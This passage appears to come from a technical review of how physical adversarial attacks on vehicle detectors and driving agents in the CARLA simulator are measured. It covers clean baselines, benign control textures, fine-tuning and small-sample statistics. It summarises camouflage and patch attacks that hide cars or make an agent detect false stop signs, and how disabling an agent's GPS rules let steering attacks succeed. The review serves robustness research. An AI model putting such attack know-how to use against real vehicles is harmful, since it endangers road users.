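*Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021) contains a similar control, although the paper presents it as a test of its own method. The attack optimises a car's camouflage by minimising three terms, which pull the network's attention away from the car, keep the texture close to a seed picture such as a smiling face, and smooth the result. The researchers repeated the optimisation without the attention term, the only one that attacks the network. The resulting texture had a similarity of 0.9987 to a benign image, where 1 means identical.

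The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the four ImageNet classifiers in CARLA. The last two columns show how much lower accuracy is with the full camouflage than with ordinary paint, and then than with the texture made without the attack term.

| Classifier | Ordinary paint | No attack term | Full camouflage | Drop from ordinary paint | Drop from harmless texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
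| Inception-V3 | 74.36 | 59.87 | 39.86 | 34.50 | 20.01 |
| VGG-19 | 40.62 | 50.00 | 30.18 | 10.44 | 19.82 |
| ResNet-152 | 73.51 | 47.87 | 32.49 | 41.02 | 15.38 |
| DenseNet | 71.91 | 75.07 | 55.42 | 16.49 | 19.65 |

The harmless texture lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by almost 26 points and raised VGG-19's by more than 9. *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* notes that accuracy moved in both directions and treats this as further evidence that the networks are vulnerable. It is also evidence against relying on the clean baseline. If a harmless texture can change accuracy this much, the accuracy with ordinary paint depends partly on which paint was used, and another ordinary car might have given quite a different figure.

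Measuring the attack against performance on ordinary paint overstates its effect on some classifiers and understates it on others, because a harmless repaint lowered some scores and raised others. With ordinary paint as the baseline, the attack looks almost four times as effective on ResNet-152 as on VGG-19. With the harmless texture as the baseline, ResNet-152 lost the fewest points of the four classifiers, and the other three lost about 20 points each. Most of the apparent difference in robustness between these classifiers came from how they responded to the harmless repaint.

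The test used one texture and four classifiers, but no detectors. Classifiers may be unusually sensitive to repainting, since a small change can switch their prediction from one of ImageNet's car categories to another. DenseNet's gain of 3 points is also small enough that the choice of images could account for some of it.

### Car colours and random camouflage

In *CAMOU*, Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate the simulator and the detector together, then used it to search for a camouflage with a low predicted detection score. According to Guesmi and colleagues, *CAMOU* used Unreal Engine 4 and attacked Mask R-CNN and YOLOv3, both trained on COCO.

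Hu and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on CAMOU, modelled their two controls on that paper. They averaged results over six real car colours (red, black, silver, grey, blue and white) for one control and over five random camouflages for the other. Averaging over several colours is better than using a single black car because it keeps one unrepresentative colour from setting the baseline.

Unusually, their attack paints one car to make the detector fail on the unpainted cars around it. They optimised the pattern at 18 locations and tested it at 18 others. The table gives YOLOv3's mean confidence in the neighbouring cars, in percent.

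| Paint on the central car | Locations used for optimisation | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Six car colours, average | 55.87 | 57.10 |
| Five random camouflages, average | 55.02 | 54.06 |
| Optimised camouflage | 51.35 | 53.25 |

Random camouflage accounts for 19% of the drop at the locations used for optimisation and 79% at new locations. Most of the optimiser's gain did not carry over to the new locations, so a control needs to use scenes not used in the optimisation. The optimised pattern beats the random average by 0.8 points at the new locations, but this difference might be chance because the average comes from only five random patterns.

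The control left even less to attribute to the optimiser when Hu and colleagues measured confidence at the new locations instead of P@0.5. The random camouflages accounted for 53% of the drop in confidence for YOLOv3, 22% for Mask R-CNN, and none for a third detector, FCOS. All these drops were under 3 points.

### Random textures in later camouflage tests

*DTA* (2022), another paper on car camouflage, included a random pattern in its CARLA comparison, along with CAMOU and the searched mosaic from the 2020 experiment (called ER in the paper). The camera was 5 to 15 metres away and no more than 30° above the car, which avoided the steep views at which COCO-trained detectors often fail. The table gives AP@0.5 for five detectors, the first two tested on a Toyota Camry and the other three on an Audi TT.

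| Detector | Ordinary paint | Random | CAMOU | ER | DTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| YOLOv4 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| SSD | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The random pattern accounts for 45% to 69% of the drop under ER, depending on the detector. The original experiment's 65% falls within that range, which is reassuring given the different victims, cars and views. The share is 56% to 80% for CAMOU and 43% to 56% for DTA, the strongest of the three. The share is smaller for stronger attacks because the drop from random paint is the same in each comparison.

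EfficientDet-D0 and YOLOv4 have almost identical clean AP, but the random pattern lowered EfficientDet-D0's by 36 points and YOLOv4's by only 10. Their confidence scores may explain the difference. With the random pattern, mean confidence in the car fell from 0.75 to 0.39 for EfficientDet-D0 and from 0.96 to 0.76 for YOLOv4. In log-odds, those are falls of about 1.5 and 2.0. The calculation is rough because it starts from averages, but it suggests that random paint affected YOLOv4's confidence at least as much, and that its AP fell less because its confidence started higher.

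*ACTIVE* (2023) used a random pattern and "naive camouflage" as controls. The figures below are AP@0.5 in percent, and the last two rows come from a second test on different cars.

| Detector | Ordinary paint | Random | Naive camouflage | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 90.67 | 70.01 | 60.26 | 19.52 |
| SSD | 92.20 | 79.01 | 59.48 | 33.56 |
| Faster R-CNN | 87.84 | 74.41 | 58.71 | 41.70 |
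| Mask R-CNN | 94.30 | 69.09 | 67.21 | 45.08 |
| YOLOv7 | 92.54 | 85.65 | 69.62 | 41.55 |
| Deformable DETR | 83.83 | 47.77 | 49.91 | 14.69 |

The random pattern causes a drop 14% to 52% as large as ACTIVE's, and naive camouflage causes one 43% to 63% as large. On YOLOv7, the more recent of the two YOLO detectors, the drop was only 7 points with the random pattern but 23 with naive camouflage. So a newer detector that is little affected by a random pattern may still do poorly on other unusual paint.

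Naive camouflage outperformed some optimised attacks. On SSD it lowered AP to 59.5, compared with 68.0 for CAMOU and 70.8 for ER, and it also beat both on Faster R-CNN. It beat CAMOU again on a segmentation model (which labels every pixel) trained on the Cityscapes photographs. The model correctly labelled 90.7% of the car's pixels in ordinary paint, 78.2% under the random pattern, 62.1% under CAMOU and 50.2% under naive camouflage. Whether camouflage counts as benign is debatable, since it is meant to hide things, though no optimiser fitted it to these networks.

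YOLOv3's AP was 76.9 under FCA, the full-body camouflage from 2021, and 70.0 under the random pattern. *ACTIVE* explains that the FCA texture can be hidden by reflections from the car's metallic surface, which FCA's optimisation did not model. The comparison shows that the finished texture lowered AP less than random colours did in this simulator, but not that FCA's optimisation was useless.

### Noise and plain patches

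PADetBench, the benchmark of 48 detectors, includes a random-noise version of its car images alongside the clean ones. Lian and colleagues limit how far the noise can change any colour value, so how good a control it makes depends on that limit. A faint grain over ordinary paint says little about a bold repaint. Their ASR also divides attacked performance by clean performance, so a drop that noise would have caused still counts as attack success. Dividing by performance on the noise images instead would give the attack's effect beyond noise:

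$$\text{success beyond noise} = 1-\frac{M_{\text{attack}}}{M_{\text{noise}}}$$

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compared their patch, AdvAD, with grey, white and random-noise patches. The patch sits at the centre of each object, so even a plain one hides part of the object from the detector. On COCO photographs, the average mAP over three detectors was 56.3% with noise, 54.2% with grey, 50.5% with white and 28.3% with AdvAD.

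AdvAD therefore lowered mAP by 22 to 28 points more than a plain patch did, depending on the control, which is convincing evidence that the optimisation had an effect. White was the most damaging control for all three detectors, and a researcher who had tried only noise would have overstated the optimiser's contribution by about 6 points. An existing attack in the same comparison, labelled NAPGuard, looks much weaker when compared with the white patch. On photographs from PASCAL VOC, another standard collection, it left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 31.2%, compared with 32.6% for the white patch.

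Zhu and colleagues define attack strength as the drop in detector performance from clean images, but their comparison has no row for images without a patch. Without that row, readers can't calculate how much a plain patch lowers performance, or what share of the attack's drop it accounts for. For CARLA, they show example pictures of patches on trucks but no scores, so the controls don't extend to rendered frames.

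### Splitting the drop

Let $k$ be the average detection rate with benign control textures, on the same views as the clean rate $p$ and the attacked rate $q$. Then

$$p-q = \underbrace{(p-k)}_{\text{benign part}} + \underbrace{(k-q)}_{\text{optimised part}}$$

and the benign share of the drop is $(p-k)/(p-q)$. If $k$ is higher than $p$, as with VGG-19, the benign part is negative and the optimised part is larger than the whole drop. A percentage share is then meaningless, and the researcher should give the two parts in points.

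The optimised part has the same weakness as any percentage-point drop, so the researcher should also report the relative loss, $1-q/k$. Compared with the random pattern, ACTIVE lowered AP by a further 33 points for Deformable DETR and 44 for YOLOv7. These drops are 69% and 51% of the AP that remained under the random pattern, so Deformable DETR had the larger relative loss despite the smaller drop in points.

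With too few control textures, the optimised part could be luck. If the attack texture were just another random pattern, it would score lower than all $n$ controls with probability $1/(n+1)$. That is about 1% with the 100 mosaics of the 2020 experiment, 17% with the five camouflages that Hu and colleagues used, and 50% with a single random pattern, which is what *DTA* and *ACTIVE* appear to have used. With one control, a gap has to be much larger than a few points to be persuasive.

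All of this treats the control as a fair sample of what the attack would look like without optimisation. Textures can differ in several ways that affect detection:

- Contrast. Smooth patterns cost Light-Head R-CNN 0.03 and mosaics 0.34, although both were random.
- Scale. Large squares remain visible at 20 metres, while fine grain blurs into a single colour.
- Coverage. A pattern over the whole body changes more of the image than one on the doors.

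In *DTA*, the random pattern covers all of the car's paintwork, but the camouflages from *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* and *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* cover only part of it. Mask R-CNN scored 0.94 on the car in ordinary paint, 0.74 under the random pattern, and 0.97 and 0.90 under the two partial camouflages. Because of this unequal coverage, the formula would give both attacks a negative optimised part. A fair control would put random colours on only the panels that each camouflage covers.

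For many attacks, a well-matched control already exists. *DTA* starts its optimisation from a random pattern and changes the colours step by step, so the starting pattern has the same resolution, coverage and tiling as the finished one. Testing several such starting patterns would require only extra rendering time. Contrast can still change during the optimisation, but a researcher can match it by shuffling the squares of the finished mosaic, which keeps its colours and destroys their arrangement. Any effect of the attack's choice of colours would then be counted as benign, so the result is best read as the effect of the arrangement alone.

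### Whether odd paint is a real weakness

Subtracting the benign part and discarding it as simulator error would be wrong, because real streets have delivery vans with full-body advertising and cars with patterned wraps. If a detector misses those too, the benign drop is a fault in the detector, and arguably a more worrying one than the optimised part, because anybody can paint random squares on a car. The safety of someone in the road depends on the total drop, but separating the two parts helps in assessing claims about the attack method and deciding how much of the result would hold outside the simulator.

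Rendered frames cannot settle this, because a drop from odd paint looks the same whether the detector would also fail on a photograph or fails only because the rendered car was already hard to recognise. The researcher has to put the same repaint on real and rendered cars. With subscripts for the two kinds of image, the part of the benign drop specific to the simulator is

$$(p_{\text{sim}}-k_{\text{sim}}) - (p_{\text{photo}}-k_{\text{photo}})$$

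If random squares painted on a car lower the detector's score by 36 points in rendered frames and 30 in photographs, the simulator accounts for 6 points, and the other 30 reflect a weakness that would also appear on real roads. If the squares have no effect in photographs, the simulator accounts for all 36 points. The views and the car model have to match between the rendered frames and the photographs, or the difference will include their effects as well.

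Neither *DTA* nor *ACTIVE* made this comparison. Each photographed two one-tenth-scale 3D-printed Tesla Model 3s, one in ordinary paint and one with the attack texture, but no third car with a random pattern. *DTA* cites limited manufacturing time and resources.

The *DTA* results offer some evidence that random paint also lowers detection in photographs. EfficientDet-D0 fell from 0.94 to 0.34 on the printed cars, a drop of 0.60. In CARLA it fell by 0.64, of which the random pattern explained 0.36 and optimisation 0.28. If random paint had no effect in photographs, optimisation would have to explain the full 0.60, more than twice its contribution in the simulator. For YOLOv4 it would have to explain 0.35 instead of 0.13. An effect from random paint seems more likely than such large increases, although the cars and views differed.

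A third printed car would test this directly, though editing photographs would be cheaper. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) repaints vehicles in COCO photographs to match either their immediate surroundings or something in the wider scene, such as grass or water, while keeping their shape. The method is meant to produce attacks without a simulator, but a researcher could use the same kind of editing to put random squares on photographed cars. The editing may leave traces that also affect the detector, so the clean case should be a car that the same software has repainted in another ordinary colour.

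## Victims fine-tuned or trained on simulator data

If random squares defeat a detector only because it barely recognised the rendered car without them, one remedy is to train the detector on rendered cars. A few thousand frames are usually enough for fine-tuning. This can raise the clean baseline, but it also changes the model, so attack results for the tuned detector may not apply to the original.

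### What tuning changes

Fine-tuning runs the detector on rendered frames, compares its predicted boxes with the true ones from the simulator, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. If the tuned detector finds nearly every car when there is no attack, its remaining misses add little to the unconditional miss rate, and the different formulas for attack success give nearly the same result.

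Fine-tuning on simulator data also affects the detector's output on photographs. Training on CARLA's lighting and car shapes can overwrite what the network learned from COCO, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

Tuning often changes the list of classes as well. COCO has 80 classes, including separate ones for cars, trucks and buses, whereas a driving study may need only "vehicle" and "pedestrian". Suppose the untuned detector labels 10 of 100 camouflaged cars "truck". If only the label "car" is counted as correct, those ten are attack successes. With a single vehicle class, they would be correct detections, and attack success would fall by 10 points even if tuning had made the cars no easier to detect. A researcher can remove this difference by merging the untuned detector's classes in the same way before comparing the two detectors.

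The range of cars also shrinks, from the tens of thousands in COCO to a simulator's few dozen models, usually in ordinary paint. A detector tuned on these may rely on features that only those models and paints share.

### Adjusting a network without retraining it

The lightest form of tuning leaves most of the network alone. Many vision networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal $x$ to a standard range:

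$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the signal's mean and variance over the training images, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned values, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If rendered frames are brighter or smoother than the photographs, the stored mean and variance no longer match the signal, and later layers receive values outside their usual range. Recomputing the two statistics on rendered frames corrects this without labels.

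*CARLA-GEAR*, a 2024 paper by Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, presents a tool that generates CARLA images with adversarial patches on roadside billboards or on the back of a truck. They updated the batch-normalisation parameters of three networks, using 100 images from random positions around a CARLA town, to improve performance on CARLA images, which differ from the Cityscapes photographs. The networks were DDRNet and BiSeNet, which label every pixel of a street scene, and AdaBins, which estimates distances from a single image.

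They also chose the weather to protect clean performance. They ruled out heavy rain, puddles, night and fog because the networks' training photographs did not cover them. They then compared five milder settings and chose clear noon, where the networks did slightly better. This reduces clean failures, but the results do not apply to bad weather.

The test has ten scenes, nine with billboards and one with the truck. Each scene has 50 images with an optimised patch, 50 with a random patch and 50 with none. The same random seed generates all three sets, so only the patch differs. The optimised patch had no large effect on DDRNet's accuracy, by the usual measure, in six of the ten scenes. The update may have helped, but DDRNet might have resisted these patches without it.

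Anyone could partly check how the update affected DDRNet, because the project page, ReTiS's *CARLA-GeAR*, offers the matched image sets for download. Running the network with its original and updated parameters on the images without a patch would show how far the update raised the clean baseline. Running both versions on the random-patch images would show whether the update made the network more or less sensitive to unfamiliar patterns. The attacked images are less suitable for this comparison because the patches may have been optimised against the updated network, which would make them more effective against that version.

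### The GARD detectors

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme called GARD on protecting AI systems from deception. Its testing software, Armory, came with CARLA images and detectors for them. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives clean and attacked results for two patch attacks, with the camera at street level or overhead. The table shows the share of real objects that the detector missed entirely. The last column shows the relative drop in correct detections, calculated from the published rates. All rows are for undefended detectors that use ordinary colour images.

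| Camera | Attack | Images | Missed when clean | Missed under attack | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street level, test set | Robust DPatch | 20 | 16% | 32% | 21% |
| Street level, test set | Adversarial Patch | 20 | 16% | 40% | 30% |
| Overhead, development set | Robust DPatch | 20 | 29% | 40% | 16% |
| Overhead, development set | Adversarial Patch | 20 | 29% | 80% | 72% |
| Overhead, test set | Adversarial Patch | 15 | 42% | 81% | 65% |

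Two of the rows have the same miss rate under attack, 40%, but the relative drop in detections is 30% at street level and 16% overhead, where the detector was already missing 29% of the objects before the attack. Comparing only the miss rates under attack would make the two attacks look equally strong.

The clean baseline does not explain all the differences. For the overhead camera, Armory also tested a detector that uses depth measurements along with the colour image. On the development set, both detectors correctly found 68% of the clean objects. Under Adversarial Patch, the colour-only detector found 19% and the one with depth found 41%. The two attacks were not identical, because the attack on the second detector had to alter depth as well as colour.

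Each test used 15 to 31 images, so all these percentages are rough, although one image can contain many objects. The results include no random patch for comparison, so they do not separate the effect of the optimised pattern from that of putting any bright rectangle in the scene.

### A COCO detector tuned to two classes

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, provide such a control for a detector from the same programme. They attacked a Faster R-CNN that Armory's developers had pretrained on COCO and then fine-tuned on CARLA images to detect only vehicles and pedestrians. They recreated 20 scenes from GARD's seventh evaluation because the original release lacked the simulator data they needed to render new patches. Each scene has a green rectangular screen on which CARLA can render a picture.

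The attack adjusts the patch to increase the detector's training error, which rises with both missed objects and false alarms. In most tests, the patch started as harmless street art from CARLA's library, and each colour value could change by at most 2, 4 or 8 steps out of 255. One attack had no such limit. The table gives AP@0.5 in percent and counts of two kinds of error over all 20 images.

| Picture on the screen | AP@0.5 | Missed objects | False alarms on background |
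|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.81 | 303 | 10 |
| Plain green | 44.74 | 302 | 10 |
| Street art | 43.29 | 306 | 15 |
| Street art, changed by up to 2 steps | 33.20 | 342 | 44 |
| Street art, changed by up to 4 steps | 17.12 | 391 | 86 |
| Street art, changed by up to 8 steps | 4.22 | 436 | 110 |
| No limit on changes | 0.00 | 476 | 157 |

The unaltered street art is an unusually good benign control because it has the same size, position and subject as the attacked versions and looks nearly identical to them. It lowered AP by only 1.5 points, while a change of 8 steps lowered it by another 39, so almost all of the drop comes from the optimisation.

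Even so, the tuned detector had a weak clean baseline. It missed 303 objects in 20 images with no patch, about 15 per image. Under the unlimited attack it missed 476, which is 173 more. Counting all 476 as successes would overstate the attack's effect on missed objects by a factor of nearly three. The detector still made some correct detections despite the AP of zero. Xu and colleagues explain that very confident false alarms outranked these detections.

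Some of the 303 clean misses may be due more to the labels than to the detector. A simulator can label a distant pedestrian who is mostly hidden behind a tree, and Nesti and colleagues warn that CARLA's labels are often too fine-grained for the usual accuracy measures. The researcher can exclude objects below a minimum visible size, provided that the same objects are excluded from both the clean and attacked counts.

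Armory's clean mAP for the overhead camera is 0.60 to 0.65, well above the 0.45 that Xu and colleagues obtained. Differences in the recreated scenes, the detector version or the metric could explain the gap. Both tuned detectors still missed many objects, so measuring clean performance is as necessary for a victim tuned on simulator data as for one trained on real images.

### Two opposite predictions

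Tuning could lower an attack's success rate by increasing the clean margins. It could also raise the rate by making the detector depend on the simulator's small set of cars. Tuning may change both the margin and how much a texture lowers the score.

Tuning may lower attack success by raising the detector's clean scores. For example, if tuning raises a car's clean score from 0.60 to 0.95, a texture that lowers the log-odds by 1 no longer hides the car at a threshold of 0.5.

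Suppose that the tuned detector was trained only on cars with plain, glossy paint in CARLA's colours. A patterned car would then differ much more from its training data than a plain one, and the same texture might lower the log-odds by 3.5 instead of 1. The score would fall from 0.95 to about 0.36, the same as the untuned detector's score under attack. If the texture lowered the log-odds slightly more, the attack would do better against the tuned detector, despite its higher clean score.

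Researchers can use a benign control texture, such as random colours, to test whether tuning has made the detector dependent on CARLA's paints or has only increased its margins. If the detector has become dependent, random colours should lower its detection rate more after tuning than before; if only the margins have increased, they should lower it less. The result may well differ between studies because it depends on how varied the tuning images were. Repainting the cars at random during tuning should make the detector much less dependent on ordinary paint.

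The published evidence bears on this only indirectly. In the 48-detector benchmark by Lian and colleagues, detectors with weak clean recall in CARLA lost a larger share of their detections under attack, which is consistent with the argument from margins. But those detectors differ in design, and none was tuned on CARLA. The street art that Xu and colleagues rendered had little effect on a tuned detector, but this is weak evidence against the second prediction because the picture was on a screen in the scene, not on the cars. A detector that is unaffected by a picture beside the road can still fail when the same picture covers a car door.

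Settling the question requires running the same attack on the same frames and the same architecture before and after tuning. Xu and colleagues give no score for the COCO-trained model on their 20 scenes, and Armory's baselines do not include an untuned version. Adding the comparison would take little extra work, because researchers already have the pretrained weights they start tuning from.

An attack texture optimised against the untuned detector may fail on the tuned one simply because the weights have changed, which complicates the comparison. To allow for this, the researcher can optimise a second texture against the tuned detector and test both detectors with both textures. Suppose the original texture hides 70% of the cars that the untuned detector finds and 30% of those that the tuned one finds. If the second texture hides 65% of the cars that the tuned detector finds, tuning has mostly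 made the original texture obsolete. If it also hides about 30%, the tuned detector is probably harder to attack.

### A tuned detector on real roads

A detector that does well on rendered frames after tuning may do badly on a real road. Gawroński and Czajewski (2026) measured this for YOLO26m, a recent detector, in *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane*, a study of roadside cameras. They took the COCO-trained version, trained it further on CARLA images with 13,577 labelled vehicles from eight maps, and then fine-tuned it on real roadside-camera photographs from DAIR-V2X. They tested all three versions on the same 500 held-out photographs. The table gives the mean IoU between detected and true vehicle boxes.

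| Training | Mean IoU on real photographs |
|---|---|
| COCO | 0.799 |
| COCO, then CARLA | 0.538 |
| COCO, then CARLA, then real roadside images | 0.888 |

Training on simulator data gave the detector a mean IoU of 0.953 on CARLA images, but made its boxes on photographs much less accurate than those of the ordinary COCO version. Further training on just 349 photographs, from a set of 500, made the detector more accurate on photographs than the COCO version.

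These averages measure how well the boxes fit the vehicles that the detector found and matched to a true box, so they leave out the vehicles it missed. The final version matched 7,108 of the 7,579 vehicles, or 94%, but there is no such count for the other two. If the CARLA-trained version found only the easier vehicles, 0.538 overstates its accuracy. Differences in labelling could also account for part of the drop, since a detector trained on a simulator's looser boxes would draw looser boxes on photographs.

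With a mean IoU of 0.538 and a rule that requires 0.5, many of the tuned victim's clean boxes would be close to failing, so a texture could cause misses that it would not cause with the COCO version. The tuned victim's attack success rate therefore does not measure how well the attack works on the COCO model that people download or on a system tuned on real road images.

Tan, Kumar and Chakravarthi (2025), in *How Real is CARLA's Dynamic Vision Sensor*, measured a similar gap for event cameras. A detector trained only on CARLA's simulated events had an mAP of 4.26 on their test recordings, while one trained on about 86% real data had 15.69. They kept the total length of the training recordings constant, so the amount of data does not explain the gap.

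Mixing photographs into the tuning set is an obvious way to limit the damage. Nader, Hatab and colleagues, in *A Compositional Simulation Framework for Testing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, trained a speed-sign detector on 1,992 CARLA images together with photographs of Chinese and German signs. But their attack results give no clean baseline, because they treat the detector's own clean output as the truth. A sign that it missed in the clean image drops out of the calculation. With that rule, recall under attack is the share of clean detections that survive, or one minus the conditional ASR. A detector that finds 30 of 100 signs and one that finds 95 could therefore get the same score. (Their attacks alter the image's pixels directly, not the sign.)

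Whatever the mix, the researcher can check for forgetting during tuning. When Gawroński and Czajewski tuned a second network, which locates the corners of each vehicle's base, they measured its error on both CARLA images and photographs after every pass through the data, and both errors fell. A researcher studying attacks can do the same in the opposite direction, tuning on rendered frames and stopping if performance on photographs starts to decline. Gawroński and Czajewski also caution that tuning adapted this network strongly to the camera angles in the photographs, and that it may do worse from other angles.

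### Overlap between tuning and attack scenes

A tuned victim's clean baseline is misleadingly high if the tuning frames are too similar to the test frames, a problem called leakage. A detector trained on images of an Audi parked at a certain kerb may partly rely on the kerb and report a car there whatever the car's texture. Its detection rates on clean and attacked images would then both be too high, and the attack would look weaker than it is at an unfamiliar kerb.

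CARLA-GeAR has some overlap of this kind. Nesti and colleagues used one town, Town10HD, throughout, so the 100 images for the batch-normalisation update apparently come from the same streets as the ten attack scenes. The risk is modest because the update changes only means and variances, which cannot store the details of a particular street. Full fine-tuning adjusts millions of weights and can memorise far more.

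Gawroński and Czajewski divided their CARLA images into training, validation and test sets, apparently without reserving any of the eight maps for testing. The IoU of 0.953 is a fair measure of how well the detector learned those maps, but it may partly reflect familiarity with their streets, and a new map would be a harder test.

Splitting the images at random does not prevent leakage, since one frame of a street corner can end up in the training set and another in the test set. The researcher has to hold out whole towns to test whether the detector relies on familiar places, whole car models to test for familiar shapes, and some colours to test for familiar paint. If clean detection is 98% on colours used in tuning and 85% on new ones, the detector depends on paint, and some of the loss under an attack texture probably has the same cause.

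The attack can overfit to a place too. Nesti and colleagues optimised each patch on 100 images from around the billboard where they later tested it. This is legitimate if the attacker chooses one billboard and knows its location, but the success rate then applies only to that billboard. Liu and colleagues showed this limitation in 2022 with a patch meant to disrupt pedestrian tracking. The patch did not generalise well when they optimised it on a single video, but it improved with five videos and again with ten.

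### The clean baseline for a driving agent

A driving agent turns camera images and other inputs into steering, throttle and brake commands. Many agents learn to drive entirely in CARLA, so they face no shift from photographs to rendered images, but they still drive imperfectly.

The equivalent of a missed clean car is a clean run in which the agent does what the attack is meant to cause. For an attack that hides a stop sign, the clean baseline is how often the agent runs the sign without the attack. For a patch meant to stop the car, it is how often the car stops for no reason. For a steering attack, it is how often the agent leaves its lane or hits something.

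Runs do not form neat pairs the way frames do. Once the agent brakes a little earlier in one run, every later camera image differs. Many agents also behave slightly differently each time under identical settings. The researcher therefore has to repeat both conditions and compare rates. If $f_0$ is the failure rate in clean runs and $f_1$ the rate under attack, Abbott's correction for insecticide trials applies directly:

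$$\text{corrected failure rate} = \frac{f_1-f_0}{1-f_0}$$

An agent that fails to stop at a stop sign in 40% of clean runs and 64% of attacked runs has a corrected rate of (64 − 40)/60, or 40%. When the clean failure rate $f_0$ is 100%, the denominator is zero, and the agent can't be used to measure the effect of an attack that hides the sign.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues tried 27 CARLA Leaderboard agents for *Dynamic Deception* (February 2026) and found only one, SimLingo, that stops fully at a stop sign and keeps driving when there is none. They suspect the competition's scoring is responsible, because it penalises running a stop sign less than many other violations. A study that hid a stop sign from one of the other agents could report a high success rate without having changed the agent's behaviour.

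In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues, 2025), a car approached a stop sign in CARLA at 85 km/h and braked once its detector was confident enough. With the ordinary sign, the car stopped with a margin of about 4 metres before the sign, but with an altered sign it stopped about 10 metres past it.

At that speed, a car covers 4 metres in less than 0.2 seconds. At 20 frames per second, a delay of four or five frames would have carried it past the sign, and a detector can easily lose that many frames to flicker. Romano Martinez and colleagues report a single stopping position for each condition and a clean detection figure of 75% for the sign. They do not name the detector, and without repeated clean runs, readers cannot tell how often the car would have overshot an ordinary sign.

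### Pedestrians in flowered shirts

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tried to make SimLingo stop where there was no stop sign. They removed the sign from a junction in CARLA's Town07 and placed pedestrians there in shirts with a picture of a red camellia. In the flower they had hidden an adversarial pattern optimised to make YOLOv5 detect a stop sign. In some tests one pedestrian wore the whole picture, and in others two pedestrians each wore half, with the halves lining up when seen from the car. The pedestrians either stood still or walked along the pavement at about the car's speed.

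They ran each condition ten times and counted a success only if the car stopped completely while the agent was reporting a stop sign. A single pedestrian never caused a full stop, and neither did a pair standing still. The table shows the results for walking pairs.

| Shirts | Full stops in 10 runs | Stop-sign reports per run | Pedestrian reports per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No picture | 1 | 13.0 | 4.6 |
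| Ordinary flower | 3 | 23.0 | 0.9 |
| Flower with adversarial pattern | 5 | 22.3 | 1.6 |

The headline success rate is 50%, but the agent also stopped once for plain shirts and three times for the ordinary flower. The corrected rate is 44% with plain shirts as the baseline and 29% with the flower. Ten runs per condition are too few to establish either effect. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance is 0.14 for 5 stops against 1 and 0.65 for 5 against 3. A good chance of distinguishing true rates of 50% and 30% would require roughly 90 runs per condition.

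The paper's conclusion that two walking pedestrians are more effective than one has stronger support, because the difference between five stops and none has a p-value of 0.03.

The adversarial pattern produced slightly more full stops than the plain flower, but the agent's perception reports do not support this advantage. With walking pairs, the optimised pattern did not produce more stop-sign reports than the plain flower. On YOLOv5, the pattern succeeded 32.57% of the time and the plain flower 0.66%. The optimisation worked very well on the model it was designed for, but the results give little reason to think that it added anything on SimLingo.

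The flower might be an example of dependence on simulator assets. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues chose it because it resembles CARLA's stop signs in colour and shape. YOLOv5 hardly ever detected it as a sign, whereas SimLingo's stop-sign reports rose from 13 to 23 per run. An agent trained on one design of stop sign may classify any red shape of about the right size as one. But the two measurements are quite different. The YOLOv5 test counted only detections at the flower's position, while SimLingo reported stop signs six times per run even with no pedestrians and no sign in view, apparently because it is cautious near junctions.

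The car never stopped for pairs who stood still in the adversarial shirts, even though they produced more false stop-sign detections (25.8 per run) than the walking pairs. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues think walking pedestrians keep the picture in view for longer, so the car slows steadily before it reaches the junction.

### Three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard

The November 2025 study by Wong and colleagues has a cleaner baseline. They tested the agents TCP, NEAT and Rails in CARLA's Town 2, on one straight road and one right turn. With no patch, all three completed both routes without an infraction. The attack counted as successful if the car stopped for good and failed to complete the route, or if it left its lane.

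A patch on the straight road stopped all three agents. The TCP test compared a patch optimised with a correction for CARLA's colours and lighting against one optimised without it, a patch of random noise, and no patch. Only the corrected patch stopped the car, and three repetitions gave the same outcome. The random noise was a benign control, and its failure to stop the car suggests that the agent was not simply reacting to an unfamiliar object on the road.

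If the runs vary independently, three clean runs without a stop would be compatible, at the 95% level, with an agent that stops for no reason up to 63% of the time. TCP's behaviour probably varies much less than that. But if it hardly varies at all, the three runs are nearly identical, and testing more roads would be more informative than adding repetitions.

The steering attacks failed at first because of the agents' other components. TCP and NEAT use a neural network to predict points along the road ahead, and a controller then converts the points into steering. Each agent also has rules that override the network when its predictions stray too far from the GPS route. The patches changed the directions the networks predicted, but the cars stayed in their lanes. When Wong and colleagues switched off TCP's rules, the attack pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT still made its turn with the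 rules off, probably because of its controller.

Wong and colleagues then bypassed the camera by manually setting the predicted direction to a constant left turn. With the rules on, the cars stayed in their lanes. This result does not depend on how realistic CARLA looks, because the false command did not come from an image. It shows that the rules can protect these agents from a steering error whatever its source, at least on the roads tested. The researchers also calculate that the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the locations in Town 2.

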